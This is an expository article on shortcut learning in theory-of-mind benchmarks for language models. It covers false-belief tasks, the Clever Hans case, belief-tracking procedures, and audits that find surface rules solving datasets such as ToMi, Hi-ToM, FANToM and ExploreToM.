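# Shortcut learning and Clever Hans effects in theory-of-mind training data

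## False-belief tasks, the datasets built from them, and the idea of a shortcut

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for the marble when she comes back?

Sally leaves a marble in a basket and does not see it being moved, so she still believes it is there and will look for it there. Psychologists call a story like this a false-belief task, in which a character misses an event and a question follows about what that character now believes or will do. It is a classic test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to reason from them. Computer scientists first used thousands of such stories only to test language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and later also began to train models on them. But a model can often get the right answer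 from a simple rule about wording or the order of events, without working out what anyone believes. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and a model that has learned one can score very well.

### The test and its control

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a false-belief test for children in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the Sally and Anne version in 1985. In that version, Anne moves Sally's marble to a box while Sally is out of the room, so Sally's belief about where it is differs from what the child knows. A child who reports only their own knowledge will wrongly answer "the box". If Sally had stayed and watched the move, a child with no notion of other people's beliefs could still answer correctly by saying where the marble is.

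*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) takes this requirement from the psychological literature, where it is called "non-merging": the task must require respondents to keep the character's mental state separate from their own. It adds a second requirement, "mentalizing", which is that no simpler process should be enough to explain success.

A false-belief story on its own does little to rule out shortcuts, because anyone who always names the first place mentioned will get Sally right. Experimenters therefore add a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character does witness the event and the correct answer changes. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in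 the other, and the rest of the story stays the same. She should believe the pitcher holds almond milk in the first version and oat milk in the second, so neither always naming the original contents nor always naming the present contents gets both versions right.

The stories also vary in how many mental states they nest. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, define the order of a question as the number of mental-state attributions needed to answer it. "Where is the marble really?" is zeroth order, and "Where does Sally think it is?" is first order. Suppose Sally glances back through a window and sees Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, but Anne doesn't notice her. Sally thinks the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Anne's belief about Sally's belief is second order, and it is false even though Sally's own belief is true. He and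 colleagues' example of a third-order question is "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks that Isabella searches for the milk?" *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) also counts mental states other than belief, classing "I think you believe that she knows" as third order.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans became famous in Germany for doing arithmetic. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, or a member of the public gave him a sum, Hans tapped a hoof until he reached the answer. Von Osten sincerely believed he had taught the horse to calculate.

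Oskar Pfungst, who worked in the psychologist Carl Stumpf's laboratory in Berlin, published his explanation in 1907. Unlike earlier audiences, he had let people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and had kept the questioner out of the horse's sight. In either case Hans stopped getting the answers right. Hans had been watching the questioner, whose posture and face unknowingly changed very slightly as the taps approached the correct number, and he took the change as his signal to stop.

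Every performance before Pfungst's tests had been consistent with two accounts, one in which the horse calculated and one in which he read people. A hundred more performances of the same kind would have been consistent with both as well. Success under the usual conditions does not identify the procedure behind it. To find that out, somebody has to arrange conditions in which the candidate procedures lead to different results. (Reading a stranger's posture that finely is an impressive skill, incidentally. It just isn't arithmetic.)

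### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, count the Clever Hans effect among several older names for one general problem. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Researchers usually split one collection of data at random, train a network on one part and test it on the other. A rule that works on the training part but fails on the test part is overfitted. A shortcut works on both parts but fails on data that differ systematically from the whole collection, while the intended rule works on all three.

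Geirhos and colleagues give an example from medicine. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone. Testing it on new scans from the same hospitals would not have revealed this, because those scans would have contained the token too.

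The people who set the task decide which rule is the intended one, but nothing in the training data identifies that rule for the network. A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because very large datasets still contain systematic regularities of this sort, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. In a belief story, the counterpart of the metal token could be as simple as the position of a container in the text.

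### The datasets

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned the child experiments into question-answering exercises for neural networks. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, reported that regularities in the existing exercises made them solvable without theory of mind, and introduced **ToMi** as a replacement. An algorithm writes the ToMi stories and tracks every character's beliefs. Le and colleagues balanced the dataset by having the algorithm discard stories until there were equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief ones. The questions concern where an object is or where someone thinks it is, and a program can score a reply by checking whether it names the correct container.

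**Hi-ToM**, the dataset of He and colleagues, extends the template method to higher-order beliefs. Over one to three chapters, five characters enter a room, may move an object from one container to another, and leave one after the other. Half of the stories also include deceptive public or private claims about where things are. Each story has five questions, one for each order from zero to four. Each question has 15 answer options, so random guessing would be right about 6.7 per cent of the time, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). Besides ordinary accuracy, He and colleagues report joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions on the same story correctly. In their 2023 tests, joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four, as one would expect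 if each extra order makes the reasoning harder.

**FANToM** replaces stories with 256 conversations written by a language model, in which characters leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes for coffee while Linda tells the others about her new dog, and the questions test whether a model's answers reflect that Kailey does not know the breed. Kim and colleagues chose conversation because written narratives tend to include sentences that reveal the answer, such as "Carlos did not see this". For each piece of information a character misses, they ask six types of question, including a free-form question about the character's belief, requests to list who knows the fact, and yes-or-no questions about each character. A list earns credit only if it is exactly right. The strictest score requires correct answers to all six types, on the reasoning that anyone who understands what each character knows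 should be able to answer in any format.

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed **ExploreToM**, presented in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, to be difficult for language models. Their program builds stories from basic actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something in private, and updates a record of each character's beliefs after every action. A search procedure favours partial stories on which a chosen language model already makes mistakes, and extends them. The correct answer to each question is either yes or no or the name of an object, container or room, and comes directly from the record of beliefs. A language model can then rewrite the story as natural prose.

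The remaining three datasets include more psychology. **OpenToM**, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), contains 696 narratives that language models wrote and people then checked and revised. The characters have preferences, personality traits and reasons for what they do. Each narrative has 23 first- and second-order questions about an object's location, the effects of moving it (such as whether it is now harder for a character to reach) and one character's attitude to another's action. Each question is a choice between two or three labels.

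**BigToM** is the source of the story about Noor. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in 200 causal templates, then drew 25 two-option items from each, 5,000 in all. Some items test predicting what a character will do, and others test inferring the belief behind an action. In **ToMATO** (2025), two language models play characters with assigned personality traits and produce both the conversation and the characters' private thoughts. The multiple-choice questions are about those mental states and have four options each.

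Of the seven, only ExploreToM had training as a stated purpose from the start. Kim and colleagues write that FANToM is "not meant for training", although they fine-tuned one model on it for comparison. Xu and colleagues did the same with OpenToM. Sclar and colleagues called existing benchmarks unsuitable as training data because they are often small or follow set scripts.

Other researchers trained models on them anyway. Three studies did so on a larger scale: *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) and *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026). In all three, the researchers also tested their trained models on held-out datasets, meaning datasets not used to train those particular models. Some datasets appear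 in both columns below because they trained several models on different data.

| Dataset | Original purpose | Training data in | Held-out test in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | evaluation | none of the three | Lu and colleagues |
| Hi-ToM | evaluation | all three | Sarangi and Salam; Zhong and colleagues |
| FANToM | evaluation | Sarangi and Salam; Zhong and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
| ExploreToM | evaluation and training | all three | Sarangi and Salam; Zhong and colleagues |
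| OpenToM | evaluation | Zhong and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
| BigToM | evaluation | none of the three | none of the three |
| ToMATO | evaluation | Zhong and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |

Zhong and colleagues write that since most of these datasets were meant for evaluation, a shortcut in one should not count as a major mistake, and that the problem begins when someone trains on it. That seems a little too lenient. A shortcut also spoils an evaluation, because a model that follows it gets credit for reasoning it didn't do. Le and colleagues made this complaint in 2019. But training does make the problem worse, because it can teach the shortcut to a model that did not use it before.

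### The training methods

All three studies further train a language model that has already been trained. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives the model a story, a question and the correct answer, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer more likely. In their comparisons, both Lu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used SFT to train models to produce only the answer, without worked reasoning.

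In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the model writes its own response, usually a reasoning trace (the text before the final answer) followed by the answer between agreed markers. A short program extracts the answer, compares it with the correct one and returns a number, the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Sarangi and Salam gave one point for a correct answer and a tenth of a point for keeping to the format. Lu and colleagues also subtracted points for wrong answers and bad formatting. These are outcome rewards, which depend on the final answer and sometimes the format, but not on whether the reasoning trace makes sense. A step reward would also give credit for a correct intermediate step, such as stating what Sally believes.

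The reward still needs a standard of comparison, because a correct answer to an easy question is less informative than a correct answer to a hard one. The studies by Lu and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes this standard from the model's own attempts. The model answers the same question several times (16 in Lu and colleagues' setup), and GRPO reinforces responses that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. This avoids training a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Sarangi and Salam used a related method, REINFORCE++, which compares each response with the rewards across a whole batch of training examples.

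## How belief tracking differs from a rule that gives the same answers

The programs behind ToMi and ExploreToM get their correct answers by belief tracking. They keep a separate record of the world for each character and update it only with what that character learns. A shortcut gives the same answers without tracking beliefs, but only in some stories.

### One record per character

Ann, Ben and Carl are in a room with four lidded boxes, and all three see a ball in box 1. Ann moves the ball to box 2 and leaves. Ben moves it to box 3 and leaves. Carl moves it to box 4 and leaves. Nobody comes back or discusses the ball afterwards.

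The tracker keeps one record of where the ball really is and one of where each character thinks it is. After each event, it updates the real location, identifies who witnessed the event, and changes their records. Everyone saw Ann's move, so every record now has the ball in box 2. Ann left before Ben moved it, so her record stays at box 2 while Ben's and Carl's change to box 3. Carl was alone for the last move, so his is the only character's record that changes to box 4. To answer "Where does Ben think the ball is?", the tracker reads Ben's record as if it described the real world, and gets box 3.

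Nested beliefs need more records, one for each chain of characters. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of this kind called SymbolicToM. B(Carl, Ben) is the record of what Carl thinks Ben thinks. After an event, SymbolicToM changes B(p₁, …, pₖ) only if all the characters p₁ to pₖ witnessed it. Carl and Ben both saw the ball go into box 3, but Ben missed the move to box 4, so B(Carl, Ben) stays at box 3. B(Carl, Ben, Ann) stays at box 2 because Ann missed every move after box 2.

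The number of records grows quickly, because n characters and m levels of nesting give nᵐ chains. That is 27 for this story at third order and 625 for Hi-ToM's five characters at fourth order. Sclar and colleagues point out that a program can save memory by reading the question first and building only the records it needs. The method in *Mind the Perspective* (2026) also starts from the question. It reconstructs the story as the first-named character experienced it, then works out the next character's experience from that version.

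Characters also learn things from each other. *UserHarness* (2026) gives rules for Hi-ToM's stories, in which a public claim can change the records of everyone present and a private claim changes only the recipient's. *LF-VideoQA* (2026) also records whether film characters believe what they hear and what they infer for themselves. Once we know who saw and heard what, and whom they believed, the rest can be worked out mechanically. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) makes this division explicit by having a network learn only who saw which event and using logic to derive the nested beliefs.

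### Three rules that skip the bookkeeping

The following three rules keep no such records. The first-container rule names the first box in the story, and the last-container rule names the last. The first-named-leaver rule takes the character named first in the question and gives the ball's location when that character left. A question is a conflict item for a rule if the rule and the tracker give different answers. Asterisks mark the conflict items below.

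| Where is the ball, according to … | Tracker | First container | Last container | First-named leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl? | 4 | 1* | 4 | 4 |
| Ben? | 3 | 1* | 4* | 3 |
| Ben, about what Carl thinks? | 3 | 1* | 4* | 3 |
| Carl, about what Ben thinks? | 3 | 1* | 4* | 4* |
| Ann, about what Ben thinks Carl thinks? | 2 | 1* | 4* | 2 |
| Carl, about what Ben thinks Ann thinks? | 2 | 1* | 4* | 4* |

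The first-container rule would give the right answer for Sally, but it fails on every question here because everyone watched Ann take the ball out of box 1. The last-container rule succeeds only for Carl, whose belief is true.

The first-named-leaver rule is harder to detect. It answers all the first-order questions correctly, and at higher orders its success depends on how the names are arranged in the question. In this story, three of the six second-order questions about two different characters are conflict items, as are four of the six third-order questions that name all three characters. A test that asked only "What does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks?" would not distinguish the rule from belief tracking. Zhong and colleagues found that the rule gets about 95 per cent of Hi-ToM right, which is possible only if conflict items for it are rare there.

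### What makes a rule a shortcut

These examples suggest a definition. Let x be an item, meaning a story with a question, let T(x) be the tracker's answer and let r(x) be the rule's answer. Let D be the training distribution, the population of items from which the training data come, and let D′ be some other population that somebody has specified. Then r is a shortcut on D, relative to D′, if:

- r(x) = T(x) for every item that can occur in D, and
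- r(x) ≠ T(x) for some share of the items in D′ that is too large to ignore.

In other words, D contains no conflict items for r, and D′ contains plenty. For real datasets, "no conflict items" has to be relaxed to "very few". Zhong and colleagues use a looser standard to screen datasets. They count a rule as a plausible shortcut if it scores at least 20 percentage points higher than both random guessing and always giving the most common answer.

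The first condition implies that the rule and the tracker give the same answer to every question in any sample from D. Any score that depends only on the answers is therefore the same for both, whether it is plain accuracy, accuracy at each order or the joint accuracy of He and colleagues. As with Hans, more tests of the same kind don't help tell them apart.

A few conflict items in D don't help much. If one item in a hundred is a conflict item, a random test of 100 questions has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains one, a model that follows the rule loses one point, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

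So an investigator has to use test items from another source or examine something other than the model's answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines the model's internals and reports a systematic mechanism for looking up which state goes with which character. Its stories have two characters who may or may not be able to observe each other. The mechanism could be specific to such stories, so the question about D′ remains.

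### A rule that follows from the way people leave

A small change to the first-named-leaver rule makes it correct for every row of the table. The new earliest-leaver rule uses whichever named character left earliest, rather than the first name in the question, and gives the ball's location when that character left.

The rule must give the same answers as belief tracking in stories where characters only leave, one after another. In these stories, anyone present for an event was also present for all the events before it. A chain's record therefore changes with every move until one of the characters in the chain leaves, and then stays fixed at the ball's location at that moment. The order of the names and the depth of nesting make no difference, so a list of departures and the ball's location at each one can replace all 27 records.

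On leave-only stories, the rule is a correct simplification of belief tracking, so it seems odd to call it a shortcut. But the proof depends on three facts about these stories: nobody returns, nobody watches unnoticed, and nobody tells anybody anything. If a story breaks any of them, the rule can fail.

Suppose Ann comes back after Ben has left, watches Carl move the ball to box 4, and leaves with him. She now believes the ball is in box 4, but the rule still gives box 2 because it uses her first departure. Using each character's last departure instead would correct this answer, but it would give the wrong answer for where Ben thinks Ann believes the ball is. Ben never learned that Ann returned, so he still thinks she believes it is in box 2. The amended rule gives box 3, because Ben's last departure came before Ann's and the ball was in box 3 when he left.

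Even a belief tracker can fail when a character watches an event secretly. Suppose Ben, after leaving, looks through a window and sees Carl move the ball, and Carl doesn't notice him. Ben now believes the ball is in box 4, but Carl still thinks that Ben believes it is in box 3. The earliest-leaver rule gives box 3 for both beliefs. SymbolicToM treats characters as witnesses if they are connected to an event in its map of the world, which roughly means they are in the same room, so it would not count Ben. Adding him as a witness would correct the record of his own belief but make B(Carl, Ben) wrong, because the program updates B(Carl, Ben) whenever both characters witness an event. To handle this story, a tracker must update B(Carl, Ben) only when Carl sees the event and believes that Ben saw it too.

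Finally, suppose Carl meets Ann outside and tells her, falsely, that he put the ball in box 1. If she believes him, the correct answer for Ann is box 1, but the rule gives box 2. Ben wasn't there to hear the lie, so he still thinks that she thinks the ball is in box 2.

The earliest-leaver rule is thus a compression relative to stories in which characters only leave, and a shortcut relative to any population of stories with enough returns, secret watching or lies. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the two populations being compared as well as on the rule itself.

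### "People look where they last saw the thing"

This rule sounds more like psychology because it is about people rather than boxes. It gives the right first-order answers in the original story, and also when Ann returns or Ben spies, since both of them last saw the ball in box 4. It fails when Carl lies to Ann, because it predicts she will look in box 2, where she last saw the ball, and she will look in box 1. One could add a clause for people who have been told something, another for people who find a clue, and so on. It is unclear at what point the growing rule would be a theory of mind.

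Comparative psychologists have debated this question about chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form concepts about regularities in behaviour, but dispute that anything is gained by supposing that they also attribute those regularities to mental states. Penn and Povinelli (2007) extended the criticism to other animals.

An animal cannot perceive another's belief directly, so to attribute one it must start from something observable, such as the other animal facing the food when it was hidden, and then predict behaviour, such as where the other animal will search. But an animal could also predict the behaviour directly from the observable cue. Povinelli and Vonk (2004), in *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind*, describe this second possibility as a system that represents and reasons about behaviours alone. Both kinds of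 animal can make the same prediction whatever cue an experimenter varies, so on this argument, more experiments of the same kind will not decide between them.

One common reply is that tracking beliefs takes fewer connections than linking each cue directly to each reaction. A person can learn where a ball is by seeing, hearing or inferring, and that information can affect where they search, what they say and what surprises them. Linking these three cues directly to the three reactions takes nine connections, while linking them through a single record of what the person believes takes six. With ten of each, the numbers are 100 and 20. If an animal learned a new cue and immediately used it to predict every sort of reaction, that would fit a single record better than direct links. Povinelli and Vonk deny that attributing mental states saves connections in this way, and they could answer that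 an abstract category of behaviour would link cues to reactions with equally few.

Andrews raises a different objection in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*. She argues that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk proposed to settle the matter is open to the same criticism they make of everyone else's. She recommends moving away from prediction tasks and giving subjects the chance to look for explanations of strange behaviour. Suppose the last-saw rule fails to predict that Ann will walk back in and go straight to box 1. Someone who thinks in terms of beliefs then has a reason to ask who has been talking to her, which the rule alone does not provide.

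For story questions, the definition of a shortcut makes this dispute less contentious. The last-saw rule is a shortcut relative to stories with lies, because some of those stories are conflict items. The fully amended rule agrees with the tracker on every story anyone can specify, so it has no conflict items. By this definition it isn't a shortcut, and it is better described as another way of carrying out belief tracking. Whether it would also involve a *concept* of belief is still a real question, but Povinelli and Vonk seem to be right that correct predictions alone can't answer it.

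### "Whoever did not see will be wrong"

Developmental psychologists have also proposed a rule that could explain correct answers without belief tracking, and this one does have conflict items, where the rule and belief tracking give different answers. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, a 2021 monograph by Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, proposes that most children who pass false-belief tasks at four or five do so without understanding belief. According to this theory, such a child uses two rules. The first is that people know something if they see it and don't know it otherwise. The second is that people act correctly if they know and incorrectly if they don't. The child doesn't consider that someone may remember an earlier situation.

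In the classic version of the task, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in cupboard A and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to cupboard B. When he returns, a child using these rules reasons that Maxi can't see the chocolate, doesn't know where it is, and will therefore look in the wrong place. The only wrong place is cupboard A, so the child reaches the correct answer by elimination, without considering what Maxi remembers.

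Nesting the beliefs doesn't help distinguish belief tracking from a rule when there are only two options. In one second-order story, John and Mary both hear that an ice-cream truck will be at the playground, and Mary later learns, without John knowing, that it will be at the school. The question is where John thinks Mary will go. John doesn't know what Mary knows, so he must be wrong about her, and the playground is the only wrong answer.

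With a third cupboard, belief tracking and the perceptual-access rules can give different answers. Maxi puts the chocolate in A, watches his mother move it to B, and leaves. She then moves it to C. Maxi believes it is in B, but the rules only exclude C and don't favor B over A. In the story of the four boxes, the rules exclude box 4 for Ben and leave three boxes, so a random choice among them is right one time in three.

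Fabricius and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 64 per cent of 132 five-year-olds passed ordinary two-option tasks. With a third option added, 61 per cent still avoided the true answer, but only about half of those children chose just the believed option. By contrast, Perner and Horn had found that 90 per cent of the four-and-a-half-year-olds who avoided the true answer chose the believed one. Across seven follow-up studies with small variations in procedure, Fabricius and colleagues found that this proportion ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

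The order of events seems to explain part of that spread. Among children who avoided the true location, 90 per cent chose the believed location when the object had been there first, but only 39 per cent did when it had been in the irrelevant location first. Fabricius and colleagues suggest that asking where the character will look "first" drew children to the place where the object was first. If so, some of these children were combining the perceptual-access rules with the first-container rule.

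True beliefs provide another conflict item. Suppose Carl comes back to the room with the four boxes. The lids are closed, so by the perceptual-access rules he doesn't know where the ball is and will look in the wrong box. The tracker's answer is box 4, where he put it. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) acknowledge in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* that many children from about four to eight or older do make this kind of mistake, although younger children usually answer correctly. They attribute the mistake to the question being confusingly trivial, since a child who has just watched the character see everything wonders why an adult would ask and looks for a catch.

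Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven. Their most informative condition put two characters in one story, one with a false belief and one who had seen the object being moved, left and come back. A child who always reports the object's real location gets only the true-belief question right, and a child who uses the perceptual-access rules gets only the false-belief question right. A child who tracks beliefs gets both right, and the children in the study performed well on both.

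Fabricius objected that the older children had raised the average and that the four-and-a-half-year-olds were at chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, reply that his analysis included children who had failed a separate false-belief test. Among those who passed it, every age group scored at least 75 per cent on true beliefs. That looks like the right comparison, because children using the perceptual-access rules should pass the separate test but fail on true beliefs. The analysis was exploratory, as Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge, so the case against Fabricius and colleagues' account of children is good but not conclusive. Their criticism of two-option tasks doesn't depend on that account, since the elimination strategy works on those tasks whoever uses it.

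### Which changes a procedure has to survive

A usable criterion has to specify a range of stories. A procedure counts as belief tracking over that range if it gives the same answers as a belief tracker throughout, including on items where any simpler rule that anyone has thought of would give a different answer. The stories have to be changed in several ways at once as well as one way at a time. Ann's return made the last-departure rule give a wrong answer only when the question also asked what Ben thinks Ann believes.

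Any reasonable range of changes must include whether a character witnesses an event, because that separates a false-belief story from its true-belief control. It must also include the number of containers, the order in which the story mentions them, and the order of the names in the question. A procedure that fails when somebody adds a third cupboard was not tracking Maxi's beliefs in the two-cupboard story either.

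Beyond that, people have to choose which situations a criterion for belief tracking should cover. Stories in which characters return, watch secretly or lie all seem fair, since these things are common in everyday life, but people also acquire beliefs in other ways. *OmniToM* (2026) labels beliefs by whether they come from perception, memory, testimony, inference or imagination. The criterion also needs a limit on how deeply beliefs are nested, since most people would probably fail if it demanded tenth-order answers. Sclar and colleagues stopped at second order and note that psychologists aim third-order tests at teenagers and adults.

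As the range of stories widens, it becomes less certain what the tracker should answer. Stories with lies need a rule about whom characters trust. Even simple stories rely on the assumption, stated explicitly in *Mind the Perspective*, that a belief stays the same until new evidence changes it, although real people forget.

Common sense can also affect people's answers. In one ToMi story pattern, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. ToMi's answer is that Ethan still thinks it is in the basket. In a small study by Sclar and colleagues, 80 per cent of people agreed when the object was a hat and the new container was a box. Only 20 per cent agreed when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry, presumably because pantries are usually near kitchens and Ethan would have noticed. The people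 who disagreed were also tracking Ethan's beliefs, but had a different idea of what he could see. Sclar and colleagues therefore added sentences in which they specified the room of each container.

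## Surface rules that solve theory-of-mind datasets

A rule such as "name the last container" succeeds on several real datasets, usually because of how the stories were produced. For example, a program that writes thousands of stories from a few templates repeats the same patterns in all of them.

### Three plots and a count of exits

Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote their stories from three templates. In each, Anne and Sally enter the kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. Nothing else happens in the true-belief template. In the false-belief template, Sally leaves before the move. In the second-order template, Sally leaves before the move, Anne leaves after it, and Sally comes back. The containers are transparent, so Sally sees the milk in the pantry, but Anne doesn't know Sally has seen it.

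Any of four questions can follow each story. The memory question is where the milk was at the beginning, and the reality question is where it really is. Psychologists ask children these two questions to check that they have followed the story. The other two are where Sally will look and where Anne thinks Sally will look.

| | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
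| Sentences in the sample story | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Exits | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The number of exits is enough to answer both belief questions. Sally will look in the fridge if there is exactly one exit, and Anne thinks Sally will look there if there is at least one. A program can therefore get every cell right by counting either the sentences or the occurrences of "exited", without tracking who left.

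Nematzadeh and colleagues had anticipated one such problem. They made the containers transparent partly because a sentence like "Sally looks inside the pantry" would have revealed the type of story. They also warned that good results on toy tasks are not enough to show reasoning.

Their experiments suggest that the warning was needed. They trained four kinds of small neural network, and the best version of each scored 100 per cent on stories containing a single plot. When they inserted irrelevant sentences at random points in the test stories, the scores fell to between 88 and 96 per cent. They also trained one network on wrong answers, in which Sally looked in the same place in both kinds of false-belief story. The network learned these almost perfectly, although it had had trouble learning the correct answers. A network that tracked what Sally saw should have had more difficulty learning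 the wrong answers.

### How ToMi mixes its stories

Le and colleagues designed ToMi to break up these patterns. Their program still begins with two characters in a room and an object in one of two containers. One character (Anne in the pseudocode) will move the object, and the other (Sally) will leave. The program then chooses at random between a short plot and a long one.

In the short plot, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves in random order, and the order determines whether Sally's belief is false. Both versions contain the same sentences, so counting exits no longer helps. In the long plot, Sally also enters the original room or a different one after leaving, and Anne may move the object before, between or after these two events. If the move isn't the last event, Anne may leave as well. A third character sometimes enters or leaves, and up to two irrelevant statements, such as that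 somebody hates a certain container, appear at random points.

The last step, in which the program discards stories until the three types are equally common, makes Anne's exit a clue to Sally's belief. A second-order false belief arises only when Sally leaves, Anne moves the object, Anne leaves, and Sally returns to the same room, in that order. According to the pseudocode, this should happen in one story in 24, and balancing raises it to one in three. As a result, about 80 per cent of the balanced stories in which Anne leaves are of this type. Sally knows where the object is in about 92 per cent of the stories in which Anne leaves, compared with 67 per cent of all balanced stories.

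### An audit for shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues became suspicious when a model they had trained on Hi-ToM did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on first- and second-order ones. They found a simple rule by hand, then devised a two-part audit to look for others. They consider a dataset prone to shortcuts if it fails either part.

The first part looks for rules. The researchers draw a small sample of questions with their correct answers, spread evenly over question categories, orders of belief and answers. They show it to a language model and ask for rules that might produce the answers. Each proposed rule becomes a short program, hₖ, which the researchers run on a separate sample, D_probe. Its accuracy is

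A(hₖ) = (1 / |D_probe|) × Σ 1{hₖ(x) = y}

Here x is a story with its question and any answer options, y is the correct answer, and |D_probe| is the number of items in the sample. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the rule's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and Σ adds these up over the sample. The comparison is with

A₀ = max(1/K, A_majority)

where K is the number of answer options and A_majority is the score from always giving the most common answer. A rule counts as a plausible shortcut if A(hₖ) − A₀ is at least 0.2 and a binomial test gives p below 0.05, meaning that a score this high would come up less than one time in twenty if the rule were really no better than A₀. Zhong and colleagues repeat the procedure three times. The margin of 0.2 is usually the harder condition to meet, because 21 correct answers out of 30 are already significant against a baseline of one half.

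A fixed margin is much stricter for some datasets than for others. With Hi-ToM's 15 options, a rule needs only about 27 per cent accuracy if no answer is especially common, but with balanced yes-or-no questions it needs 70 per cent. A rule that is always right on some of the yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest can reach 70 per cent only if it applies to at least 40 per cent of the questions, so a perfect shortcut for a rarer type of question would go undetected.

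The second part looks for clues in the wording of the answer options. For a feature Z, such as an option's length or how many words it shares with the story, and a label Y for whether the option is correct, the researchers calculate the mutual information:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a feature value z and a label y. The numerator is how often they occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. Dividing by the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain the label is without the feature, gives a value from 0, where the feature gives no information about the label, to 1, where it determines the label. The lexical score, S_lex, is the average over all the features, and a score of 0.15 or more flags the dataset.

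For a single two-valued feature and two equally common labels, 0.15 corresponds to a clue that predicts the correct label about 72 per cent of the time. But averaging can hide much stronger clues. If one of seven features determines every answer and the other six are useless, S_lex is 1/7, or about 0.14, and the dataset passes. Using the highest feature score instead of the average would avoid this.

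Zhong and colleagues applied the audit to eight datasets. It flagged ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. It did not flag OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM or MuMA-ToM. The last two combine video with text.

### The rules it found

| Dataset | Rule | Share of items covered | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | If the question asks "In which room", name the only or most prominent room | 58% | 98% |
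| ExploreToM | If it asks about a container, name the last one mentioned | 42% | 72% |
| ToMi | If it contains "really" or "now", name the final container | not stated | 100% |
| ToMi | If it contains "beginning", name the first container | not stated | 98% |
| FANToM | If it asks whether somebody knows something, answer yes if their name appears in the short context | not stated | 85% |
| FANToM | If one of two options contains "does not provide", choose the other | not stated | 100% |
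| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the "outermost agent" leaves | not stated | about 95% overall, 99% at third and fourth order |

The two rules together should get 0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.871 of the ExploreToM items right, which matches the reported 87 per cent. Adding a rule that names the first container for questions about the beginning raises this to 91 per cent. The 87 per cent presumably describes a version without ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions, since the shares for rooms and containers already total 100 per cent. Lu and colleagues removed the yes-or-no questions from their own training data because the answers were highly biased, which would have given a model another shortcut.

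The room rule mostly works on questions that test little, because if a story mentions only one room, a model will name it whether or not it tracks beliefs. The container rule, by contrast, fails on 28 per cent of its questions, or about 12 per cent of the dataset. A model that learned only these rules would keep getting those questions wrong. The models that Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM scored between 93 and 96 per cent, so they must have learned something more than the three rules, though it could have been a better shortcut.

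ToMi is a weaker case. The correct way to answer "Where is the apple really?" is to find where the apple ended up, which is what the rule does. The rule for "beginning" is also close to the intended procedure, and its 2 per cent of errors may come from irrelevant statements that mention a container before the story gives the object's location. Both are control questions from the child experiments, where they are supposed to be easy.

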